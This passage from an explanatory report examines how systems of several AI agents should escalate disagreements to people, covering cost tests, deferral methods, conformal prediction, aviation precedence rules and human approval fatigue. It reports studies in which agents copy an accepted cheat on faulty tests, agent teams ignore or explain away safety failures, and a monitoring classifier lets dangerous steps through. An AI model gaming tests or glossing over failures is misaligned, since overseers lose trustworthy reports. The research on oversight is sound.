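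A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, but 82% cheated when the record marked it as accepted. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates don't carry over directly to invoices. In one experiment without a planted cheat, a third of agents still cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Models differed too. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. In a team of more easily influenced models, an agent like that would be the lone dissenter, and a majority vote would overrule it.

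Agents may also fail to object because each treats the problem as another agent's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the software than when one agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models.

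In each team, a manager agent divided the program among eight coders. The teams tested the complete program on patient data less often than single agents did, so they found fewer of its failures. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. These differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted statistically for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. That estimate may be somewhat high because the LLM that classified the behaviour had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support each finding with a quotation. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was 3 to 17 points and the same behaviours explained less of it. All the models came from Anthropic.

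Letting the agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written statement of the safety requirements plus one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and able to change any part of it. Nothing in the original teams would have triggered an escalation, because each coder could finish its own part without disagreeing with anyone.

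### Checking the agreed cases

A system that asks a person to decide only when its agents deadlock never shows that person the errors the agents share. This can be falsely reassuring. When the only answers are "pay" and "hold", one of two disagreeing agents is always right, so a person who sees only disagreements never sees both agents fail. Better statistics on the votes don't solve this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, the scores of several AI judges cannot reveal an error they all share unless there is an outside reference to compare them with.

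One reply is that a person can provide that reference by checking a random sample of the agreed cases. Ding and Wu (2026) did this in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* when looking for faulty tasks in a security test for AI agents. One model classified all 1,507 tasks twice, and the two rounds agreed on 1,400. Experts settled the other 107. Reviewers who could not see the model's labels then checked 90 of the agreed cases and found two wrong, which suggests about 12 errors among the 1,400. Ding and Wu warn that this estimate is not an upper limit. In a simple random sample, two errors in 90 would be compatible with any error rate from about 0.3% to 8%.

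The time needed to find errors in agreed cases depends mainly on how rare the errors are. In *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026), reviewing an accepted item took between 2.2 and 2.7 minutes. At the faster pace, finding one error takes about 45 minutes if 5% of agreed cases are wrong, as in Gun's unanimous negatives, and more than four hours at Ding and Wu's estimated rate of 0.85%. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, a department would have to check about 300 cases and find no errors, which would take about 11 hours.

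A two-minute look may not be enough, however. Suppose the agents agree on 100 invoices and are wrong about 13, as in the example with correlated agents, and a reviewer is right 70% of the time. The reviewer would object to about 9 of the wrong answers and 26 of the right ones, so roughly three objections in four would be mistaken. A useful check needs better evidence than the agents had. Gun's readers saw whole reports instead of selected passages, and a manager could phone the supplier on a number that did not come from the letter. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) also distinguishes using disagreements as a work queue from treating agreement as proof. Its rule is that agreement "cannot close a case", because two models can share the same gaps in their sources.

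Random checks also correct only the cases they include, so a 2% sample will catch about 2% of the shared errors. Sampling can still be worth the effort when the errors have a common cause, because finding one may lead to a repair that fixes many others. Gun's 16 misses pointed to a handful of rules that an engineer could change.

Software can direct the reviewer to more suspicious cases. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal activity to rank the claims that both models had accepted by how doubtful they were. Of the top 10%, 31–48% were false, compared with 5–18% of a random sample. The detector was much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of data, and it needs access to a model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually lack.

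Their other method uses only the models' answers. It puts a claim and its opposite to each model separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. But the method misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, as two invoice agents misled by the same forged letter would.

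Random checks are especially poor at catching fraud. If one in 2,000 of the invoices the agents agree on is fraudulent, a department would have to check almost 1,400 for an even chance of finding one, and by then the money might be gone. It would do better to telephone a supplier before paying whenever the supplier's account number has changed, even if both agents have answered "pay".

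## How a system decides which disagreements to send to a person

Whether a person should settle a disagreement depends on how much better that person would decide it than a rule would, and on what a wrong decision costs. Let h be the probability that the arbiter is right about splits of this kind, m the same probability for the best automatic tie-break, L the loss from a wrong decision, and c the cost of the arbiter's attention and of the delay. On average the tie-break loses (1 − m)L, while asking loses (1 − h)L + c. Asking is cheaper when

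(h − m) × L > c.

Suppose three agents check the €40,000 invoice. When they disagree, the majority is right 80% of the time, while a manager who phones the supplier is right 95% of the time. One wrong decision in ten loses €40,000 and the other nine cost almost nothing, so the average loss from a wrong decision, L, is about €4,000. Asking the manager therefore reduces the expected loss by (0.95 − 0.80) × €4,000 = €600. If the manager's time and the delay cost €40, the department should ask, because the saving is greater than the cost.

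A manager who only rereads the file might be right on 70% of splits. Then (0.70 − 0.80) × €4,000 = −€400, so the department loses €400 per split on average, before paying for the manager's time. The loss grows with the stakes, L, so if the department escalated every payment above a certain amount to this manager, it would lose most on the largest payments.

The difference can also be positive but too small to justify the cost of asking. For a disputed €12 parcel, even the manager who telephones saves at most 0.15 × €12 = €1.80. If asking this manager costs €40, it is worthwhile only when a wrong decision would lose more than €267.

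A single figure for L does not show that a wrong payment costs far more than a wrong hold. Over 100 splits, the majority vote makes 20 mistakes, including two lost payments totalling €80,000. A manager who makes only five mistakes but lets three forged letters through costs the department €120,000. When the costs of mistakes differ this much, the department should compare the expected losses directly.

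### When the arbiter can be wrong too

Machine-learning researchers have long studied a simpler form of this test, the *reject option*, which lets a classifier decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace it to C. K. Chow's 1957 work. Under Chow's rule, an error carries a penalty of 1, and the classifier rejects a case if the probability of its most likely answer is below 1 minus the penalty for a rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two possible answers. If the penalty for a rejection is 0.2, the classifier answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between.

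Setting h = 1 in the escalation test gives Chow's rule, m < 1 − c ÷ L, which therefore assumes that whoever receives the rejected case is always right. For the invoice, c ÷ L is 0.01, so the department would ask a manager about any split on which the tie-break was less than 99% likely to be right. That threshold falls to 94% if the manager is right on 95% of splits, and to 69% if the manager is right on 70%.

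Recent work on LLM agents often still assumes that the human is always right. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) use Chow's threshold and count the recorded human decision as correct by definition. They gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a lender had approved a loan or whether readers had labelled a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases, which let the researchers find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

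That point ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models. By this estimate, those two would escalate most cases even if told the rule never failed. The point differed by 25 percentage points between two models in the Qwen3.5 family, so a department can't infer it from a model's maker or size. When the prompt gave no accuracy figure, the models overestimated themselves in 66% of 304 combinations of model and case type. Each model worked alone, and newer ones may do better.

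Stating the costs mainly helped models that could reason at length. When the prompt said that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, and the model had more room to reason, GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice in 87.1% of cases, up from 64.7%. Qwen3.5-9B made almost no mistakes after training on worked cost calculations, provided the prompt included the accuracy figure. Without that figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. The department would do better to have ordinary software do the arithmetic, using accuracy figures from past cases.

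Overconfident agents can lead the software to act when it should ask a person. If the agents report that a vote is 97% likely to be right when the true figure is 80%, software with a threshold of 94% acts on it. That loses €800 on average, while asking the manager who telephones would have cost €240 (€200 in mistakes and €40 in time). Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same escalation test for a small AI model that can hand its work to a stronger model instead of a person. Shaikh proves that the extra loss from a poor decision to hand over is limited by the error in the small model's estimates, and concludes that better estimates matter more than a more sophisticated rule.

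*Learning to defer* drops the assumption that the arbiter is infallible. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) train a model to hand a case to a person only when that person is likely to do better. They prove that this reduces to the reject option if the person's expected loss is the same in every case. It usually varies, and they give the example of a program that screens for melanoma and does badly on tumours without pigment. Chow's rule would send those patients to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising such tumours, the program should answer despite its uncertainty. The same might be true of invoices in Hungarian if neither the agents nor the manager can read them well.

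Madras and colleagues tested the idea with simulated decision-makers. In practice, someone has to measure h, using only cases where the agents disagree. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) estimate the accuracy of each person or AI system separately for each type of case, from a running count of right and wrong decisions. They start each count with a few imaginary cases so that a short record doesn't count for too much. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a manager who has been right three times out of three gets 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, instead of 100%.

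Bhatt and colleagues also show that choosing who decides is worthwhile only if the candidates differ in accuracy or cost. However, their method scores each candidate by dividing accuracy by cost, which leaves out L. An agent that is right 60% of the time for ten cents therefore scores higher than a manager who is right 95% of the time for €40, whether the dispute concerns a €12 parcel or a €40,000 payment.

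Measuring h costs money as well. To estimate a manager's accuracy to within about ten percentage points, a department needs the manager's decisions on some 80 splits of the same kind, which cost €3,200 at €40 each, and it must later find out who was right. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that most work on learning to defer takes this information as given, and it aims to limit expert queries during training. According to *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), other researchers have extended learning to defer to cover several experts and experts who were not included in training. The accounts department would need both extensions, because the clerk and the buyer are good at different disputes and staff change.

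### Round limits, vote thresholds and a sequential test

A department with no estimate of h or m can still use a simple trigger. With a round limit, the software escalates if the agents still disagree after, say, five rounds. With a vote threshold, it escalates if fewer than four of five agents agree. Both are easy to build and explain, but neither accounts for the stakes or for who will answer, and neither catches a wrong consensus. A vote threshold also gives an agent that is 51% sure the same weight as one that is 99% sure.

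A round limit allows every dispute the same number of rounds, although another round is worth far more in some disputes than in others. Suppose the agents' current answer is 85% likely to be right. Acting on it would lose €600 on average, and asking the manager would cost €240. One more round costs €1 and is equally likely to raise the probability to 99% or lower it to 71%. At 99%, the software would act, at an expected loss of €40, and at 71% it would ask the manager, at a cost of €240. Running another round before deciding therefore costs €141 on average, €99 less than asking at once.

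The average of 99% and 71% is still 85%, so debate can be worth paying for even if, as *Debate or Vote* suggests, it does not on average move agents closer to the truth. Shaikh compares this to a stock option, which has value even when nobody can predict whether the share will rise or fall. But if the round is uninformative, with the agents repeating themselves and the probability staying at 85%, the department has wasted €1 and will waste another in each further round.

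*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* replaces the fixed limit with a test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each round, an LLM judge gives a score s between 0 and 1 for how closely the agents' positions match. Earlier debates show how scores are distributed when the agents have converged (f₁) and when they haven't (f₀). The software adds log[f₁(s) ÷ f₀(s)] to a running total. It stops with "consensus" when the total reaches 2.94 and with "no consensus" when it reaches −2.94. These thresholds keep each kind of mistake to about 5% if the scores in different rounds are independent, but scores in a debate are not quite independent.

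In the paper's worked example, a first score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate with "consensus". A score of 0.20 adds −3.93 and ends it with "no consensus". The paper recommends sending such cases to a stronger model or a person. A score near 0.55 adds almost nothing, so the agents go on to a second round.

On school mathematics problems, the test stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and used about four model calls per problem, compared with 15 for a five-round debate. Its accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 99.0% for the debate, but 200 problems are too few to confirm that difference. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, it ran to its limit of eight rounds 99.5% of the time. It used about 32 calls per question and reached 94.2% accuracy, while a single vote among the three agents reached 94.4% with three calls.

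The judge's scores explain the second result. For this experiment the researcher had fitted one distribution to debates that ended in right answers and the other to debates that ended in wrong ones, because stopping early is useful only if the answer is right. On the general-knowledge questions the scores averaged 0.93 before right answers and 0.95 before wrong ones, so the system could not use them to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, however many rounds it ran. A trial with 40 questions had shown this before the main experiment.

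Where a debate goes when it reaches the limit therefore matters a great deal. The paper suggests sampling 1% of these debates for later analysis. Under that policy, nearly all the wrong answers to the general-knowledge questions would have gone out without anyone seeing them.

### Narrowing the answers to a list of candidates

The test in *Sequential Consensus* determines when the system stops, but it doesn't produce a list of answers for a person to choose from. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does both, called Conformal Social Choice. Each agent gives a probability for every possible answer, and the software averages the agents' probabilities for each answer. Answers whose average reaches a threshold become candidates. If there is one candidate, the system acts on it. If there are several, it asks a person to choose among them. If there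 are none, it sends the whole case for review.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a technique for attaching a known error rate to a set of possible answers. Suppose the department has 99 old invoices whose right answers it now knows, and wants the right answer to be among the candidates at least 95% of the time. It runs the agents on these invoices and scores each invoice as 1 minus the average probability the agents gave the right answer. It then sorts the scores and takes the 95th lowest. If that score is 0.7, the threshold is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. In general, for n old cases and a permitted miss rate α, the department counts up from the lowest score to position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

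Now a new invoice arrives, and three agents state their probabilities for four possible actions.

| | Pay to new account | Pay to old account | Hold | Return to supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Agent 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Agent 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Under a majority vote, the system would pay into the new account, two to one. With these averages, "pay to new account" and "hold" both reach the threshold of 0.3, so the system asks the manager to choose between them. If the averages had been 0.80, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, it would have paid without asking. If they had been 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, no action would have reached the threshold, and the manager would have had to start from the beginning.

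Wang and colleagues tested the method on 4,158 exam questions from eight subjects, most with ten possible answers, after calibrating it on another 4,158. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated each question for four rounds. They disagreed at first on 1,963 questions and ended up agreeing on a wrong answer to 469 of these (23.9%). A system that sends a question to a person only if the agents still disagree at the end would have accepted all 469 wrong answers. Including questions on which they agreed from the start, the agents settled on a wrong answer to 586 questions. The method found more than one candidate answer for 480 of those (81.9%) and would have sent them to a person.

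The method would also have sent a person 31.9% of the 3,434 questions on which the agents were unanimously right. About 30% of the unanimous answers it flagged were wrong, compared with about 4% of those it didn't flag, so the flag is informative. But its performance varied widely by subject. In law, the method flagged 97.5% of the wrong consensuses and 95.9% of the correct ones, so it hardly distinguished them. In mathematics, it flagged four of 35 wrong ones, because the agents were nearly as confident when wrong as when right. It worked best in chemistry, where it flagged 82.5% of the wrong ones and 18.8% of the correct ones.

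The share of questions sent to a person varies just as widely. When the system acted as soon as a debate produced a single candidate, it escalated 1.8% of the mathematics questions and 93.8% of the law questions, and about 37% across all eight subjects. It was right on between 90.0% and 96.8% of the questions it settled itself before the final round, depending on the subject. When it stopped as soon as the agents agreed, its accuracy was between 67.9% and 94.9%. As Wang and colleagues stress, the agents had not become any better at answering the questions. The system was more accurate because it left the doubtful ones to a person.

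Simpler rules caught almost as many errors. The table shows how often each rule flagged the unanimous answers after the last round. The researchers measured the first four rates, and the last was calculated from their counts.

| The system asks a person if | Wrong consensuses flagged | Correct consensuses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| There are several candidates | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| The highest average probability is below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
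| The highest average probability is below a threshold tuned for each subject | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| The probabilities are too spread out, with a limit tuned for each subject | 80.0% | 35.1% |
| The agents disagreed in the first round | 80.0% | about 40% |

Compared with the fixed threshold of 0.95, the list of candidates caught about 15 more wrong answers but also sent a person about 175 more correct ones. Whether that is better overall depends on L and c. The last rule needs only a record of each agent's independent judgment before the debate, without probabilities or calibration. It would have sent about 47% of the questions to a person.

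Unlike the simpler rules, this method guarantees that the right answer is among the candidates at least 95% of the time, even if the agents' stated probabilities are poor. The guarantee holds on average over all questions, not for each question or for the ones the system answers by itself. It requires new cases to resemble the old ones, so a new kind of forged letter could invalidate it without warning. It also applies only to a round chosen in advance, so a system loses it by stopping at the first round with a single candidate, as in the experiment on human attention.

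A stricter guarantee can make the list useless. When the guarantee rose from 95% to 99%, the list for an average law question grew from about seven of the ten possible answers to about nine. The agents became more confident as they debated, even on the questions they got wrong. To cover those rare questions, the method had to include answers that the agents considered almost impossible.

A list of candidate answers adds little when only two answers are possible. For a disputed invoice, the list would be "pay" and "hold", which the manager already knew. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call such a result a tautology and treat it as a plain rejection. At a threshold of 0.3, the system would act whenever the likelier answer had a probability above 0.7, which is the same as Chow's rule.

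These experiments also leave h unknown, because no person answered the escalated questions. After the debate, a majority vote among the agents was right on 66.7% of the law questions. Escalation would save something only if an arbiter, choosing from about seven answers, did better than the vote on the escalated questions. A lawyer might well do better, but the clerk on duty probably wouldn't.

### Comparing the agents' reasons

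Rules that use only votes or probabilities treat all evenly split disputes alike. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *ambiguity rejection*, where a case lies close to the boundary between two answers, from *novelty rejection*, where it resembles nothing the system has learned from. A letter that could equally well be genuine or forged is ambiguous, while an invoice in an unfamiliar currency and format may be novel. The manager could telephone about the letter, but the invoice might need a specialist.

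Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, try to distinguish kinds of dispute by comparing what the agents wrote. In their content moderation task, five agents decided whether a platform should keep or remove a comment. All five ran on GPT-5.4-Nano, but each had a prompt with a different priority: preventing harm, understanding context, upholding community norms, protecting free expression, or applying the law. Software converted each agent's written reasons into a list of numbers representing their meaning, then measured how similar each pair of agents' reasons were. An average similarity of at least 0.72 counted as similar reasoning, and the same verdict from at least four of the five agents counted as agreement.

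This sorts each comment into one of four states. The table shows the results for 1,000 comments from a public collection that keeps each human annotator's ratings. Human disagreement is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents' reasons | Agents' verdicts | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
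| Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak are most interested in the 127 comments in the last row. If agents point to the same features of a comment and still reach opposite verdicts, they may be weighing values differently, and more information would not settle that disagreement. In one case, the agents agreed that a comment contained degrading language about a group in a political context. The harm and community agents judged that it should be removed, and the free-expression and legal agents judged that it should stay. The researchers admit that missing context could explain this split too, since the comment didn't make clear which group it meant.

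The two invoice agents would be in the same state if both wrote that nobody had confirmed the letter, but one answered "pay" and the other "hold". They would disagree about how much risk the company should accept, which is a question for whoever sets the policy. If they had instead read different copies of the supplier database, their reasons would differ as well, and somebody should compare the records first. In a dispute about values, h is harder to define, because the arbiter's decision may matter more for its authority than for its accuracy.

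Wawer and Chudziak tested whether the method could pick out the quarter of comments on which human annotators disagreed most. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen comment from that quarter above a randomly chosen comment from the rest, where 0.5 is chance. The four states scored 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the spread of the agents' votes alone and 0.68 for the difference between their reasons alone. A classifier trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement scored 0.73.

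This is a modest improvement, and most of the difference in the table is between comments on which the agents agreed and comments on which they didn't. Among the 762 comments on which their verdicts differed, average human disagreement was 0.73 or 0.81, depending on whether the agents' reasons were similar. Similar wording is also weak evidence of similar reasoning. "The letter is genuine" and "the letter is not genuine" share nearly every word, and software of this kind may rate them as similar.

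The test also measures disagreement among annotators rather than errors by the agents. Annotators can all agree on a comment that the agents misjudge, and they can disagree because a comment is unclear or because some of them were careless. So the method may find contested comments but miss those where a person would correct the agents. No moderators took part, so the study can't show whether escalating these comments would improve any decision.

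All five agents shared one model, so their disagreements came from their instructions. When the researchers gave all five the same prompt, the advantage over comparing reasons alone disappeared. The advantage appeared again in separate runs with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3, but each run still used a single model for all five agents, so they could all misread a comment in the same way.

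## When a fixed rule or a safe default is better than asking

The escalation test compares asking the arbiter with the best alternative. A department has at least five alternatives besides a vote, and they suit different deadlocks.

| Alternative | Suits a deadlock in which | Unsuitable if |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking of agents | the agents must act within seconds, or one of them has a much better record | the top-ranked agent can do serious damage when it is wrong |
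| A random draw | the options are about equally good and any of them beats waiting | one option is far more dangerous than the others |
| A further agent as judge | evidence already on file can show which answer is wrong | the deciding fact is missing, or the agents have conflicting goals |
| A reversible trial | results arrive quickly and somebody can undo the action | the first attempt already does the harm |
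| Doing nothing | waiting costs little | the problem gets worse by the hour |

An agent acting as judge should look at the evidence, not at how well the others argue. Anthropic withholds an agent's own explanations from the classifier that checks Claude Code's steps, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Adding those explanations and the output of the agent's tools made the classifier worse at catching harmful steps. In an early test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary steps but let through 17% of 52 dangerous ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A judge for the two invoice agents could likewise read the invoice and the file but not the agents' paragraphs, though a forged letter might still deceive it.

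When two programming agents disagree about how to speed up a web page, a trial works well because each can run its version on a copy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with such agents, recommends checkpoints that let people undo mistakes, so they don't have to catch every one beforehand. A trial doesn't suit the invoice, because a payment of €1 would show that the account exists but not that it belongs to the supplier.

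### Precedence fixed in advance

A ranking works only if everyone who has to follow it knows it before a disagreement arises. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, partly because one crew followed instructions from an air traffic controller and the other followed instructions from a conventional computer. No AI agents were involved, so the case is evidence about precedence rules in general.

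A Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people aboard were on crossing courses at about 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and commands the crew to climb or descend when a collision is close. The two units coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

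| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | | The controller orders a descent |
| 36 | TCAS commands a descent, and the crew complies | TCAS commands a climb, but the crew, already starting down, continues |
| 29 | | The controller repeats the order |
| 22 | TCAS commands a faster descent, and the crew complies | |
| 13 | The crew reports its descent, but the controller misses the message | |
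| 8 | | TCAS commands a faster climb, but the crew keeps descending |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor, who was in command, answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing crew had no such conflict, because the controller had not told them to change height. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Either TCAS or the controller would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had given priority to the same one. Under TCAS alone, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. The BFU also concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not sent the Boeing down too.

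The Tupolev crew had no clear rule on whether TCAS or air traffic control took priority. Their manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions but also prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS command. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The operating procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, left the decision to the pilot's judgement. Training guidance from 1997, which ICAO (2002) reproduced after the accident, had already advised pilots to follow TCAS, but the BFU found that this guidance partly contradicted ICAO's other texts.

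The controller lacked the information to settle the conflict himself. He did not know what TCAS had commanded, and his radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. He told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. He was also working alone at two desks while his colleague rested, and an Airbus was calling him on another frequency. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

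Since ICAO changed its procedures in 2003, pilots must follow a TCAS command even if the controller orders something else, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains that TCAS takes precedence because the controller may not know about the command and because the commands to the two aircraft complement each other. The same paper describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, in which a crew also manoeuvred against TCAS after a contrary order from a controller.

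The new rule also defines when TCAS has precedence. *ACAS Bulletin 22* reminds crews that the pilot must obey the controller until TCAS issues a command to climb or descend. Under ICAO procedures, warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take precedence over TCAS. Under the British version, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a controller who hears of a command must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew report that they are clear of the conflict. The accounts department could write an equally specific rule, under which "hold" takes precedence over "pay" from when a supplier's account number changes until somebody confirms the new one by telephone.

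Pilots often fail to follow the TCAS rule. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, used radar data covering nine million flight hours and classified only 38% of TCAS commands as followed. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the command, but crews still flew almost a third incorrectly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), reports that 34% of the manoeuvres went in the opposite direction. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* proposes autopilot functions as a remedy. Software can apply a ranking of AI agents every time, so it matters more that the ranking is right.

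### When either choice will do

A fixed ranking can also waste effort, because it ignores what each agent loses by giving way. Suppose two robots compete for the same goal. The first is 3 steps from it and 5 from the alternative, while the second is 4 steps from it and 8 from the alternative. The team needs 8 steps to finish under a rule that always favours the first robot, but only 5 if the second gets the goal.

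*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) compared such a rule with a procedure that lets the agents choose. Teams of two to six agents, each steering one robot, ranked their goals and exchanged the rankings once. When robots wanted the same goal or square, each agent involved independently named the robot that should have it. If the agents named different robots, they waited one step and tried again. If they disagreed again, the software picked a winner at random.

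The seven models tested produced 8,511 conflicts in 3,500 runs. The software needed a random draw in less than 1% of conflicts for five of the models, 9.3% for Llama 3.2 3B and 16.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. With every model, the teams still finished 0.28 to 2.76 steps faster on average than under the fixed rule. Runs in which a team failed to finish within 100 steps fell from 37 to 9.

Most of this gain probably came from the agents considering distances, since they drew lots only as a last resort, so the study does not show that drawing lots beats a ranking. Some runs got slower, and teams running the two Llama models took longer on average than a simple program that used no LLM. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the agents in each team knew all the distances, wanted the same outcome and ran on the same model. Sharing a model probably helped them predict one another's choices,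 though it can also make agents repeat one another's mistakes.

The draw did guarantee that no conflict went beyond two rounds, so the agents couldn't fall into a livelock over who should give way. The accounts department could draw lots to choose between paying today, paying in halves and paying in 60 days, because the amounts differ by at most €800. It should not draw lots between "pay" and "hold", because half the draws would send €40,000 to an account that nobody has confirmed.

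### One person and many requests

Using a rule for some disputes also leaves the arbiter more time for the rest. Suppose one arbiter can handle μ cases an hour, λ cases arrive in an average hour, and both the arrivals and the handling times vary at random. The average time from a case's arrival to its decision is then

1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours.

If an arbiter can handle six cases an hour and three arrive, each case takes 20 minutes on average, including the wait. At five arrivals an hour the average is 60 minutes, and at 5.7 it is 200, although the arbiter is still idle 5% of the time. Delays get this long because cases arrive in clusters and a busy arbiter has little free time to clear them. At six or more arrivals an hour, the average delay grows without limit.

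Reducing arrivals from 5.7 an hour to five removes only about one case in eight, but it cuts the average time by 70%. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, adding a second arbiter to the same queue would cut the average from 200 minutes to 13. The escalation test should therefore weigh the delay that each case causes for the others against the benefit of asking. At five arrivals an hour, sending one more case to the arbiter adds about six hours of delay in total, five of them to other cases.

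The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but one event can make many agents send requests at once. If 12 requests arrive together, the arbiter needs two hours to clear them, even if no others were waiting.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis sent a spike of requests for help that created a backlog. The cars were uncertain about the junctions rather than in disagreement with one another, but requests from agents that disagree can pile up in the same way. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and some answers came so late that the delay added to the congestion.

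Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street. Waymo paused its service in the area and directed the cars to pull over. It had made the cars request confirmation as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer of them. After the outage, it began giving the cars more information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. Stopping to wait for an answer may be safe for one car at a quiet junction, but many cars doing so at once can block a city's streets.

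### Approving without looking

Even without a queue, a person who gets many requests may stop reading them. The best figures are for permission requests from a single agent, not disagreements between agents. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, compared with 93% in an earlier account. This doesn't show that users have stopped reading them, because most requests are probably harmless. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

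Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not why. During a coding task, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

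This decline supports the claim that frequent requests make approval automatic, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure. Even early in a session, about 83% of the testers approved the dangerous command. They may have brought the habit of approving from other work, or taken less care because the code was not their own. The decline may also be partly because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

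People seem to catch more threats when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which about 34% of the commands were threats. The average player missed one threat in three. Anthropic's testers, who saw a single dangerous command among many safe ones, did far worse. The players also knew what to look for, so the rarity of threats is only one possible reason for the difference.

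The content of a request also matters. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, though they may often do so because they prefer another approach. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval and were no longer reviewing anything.

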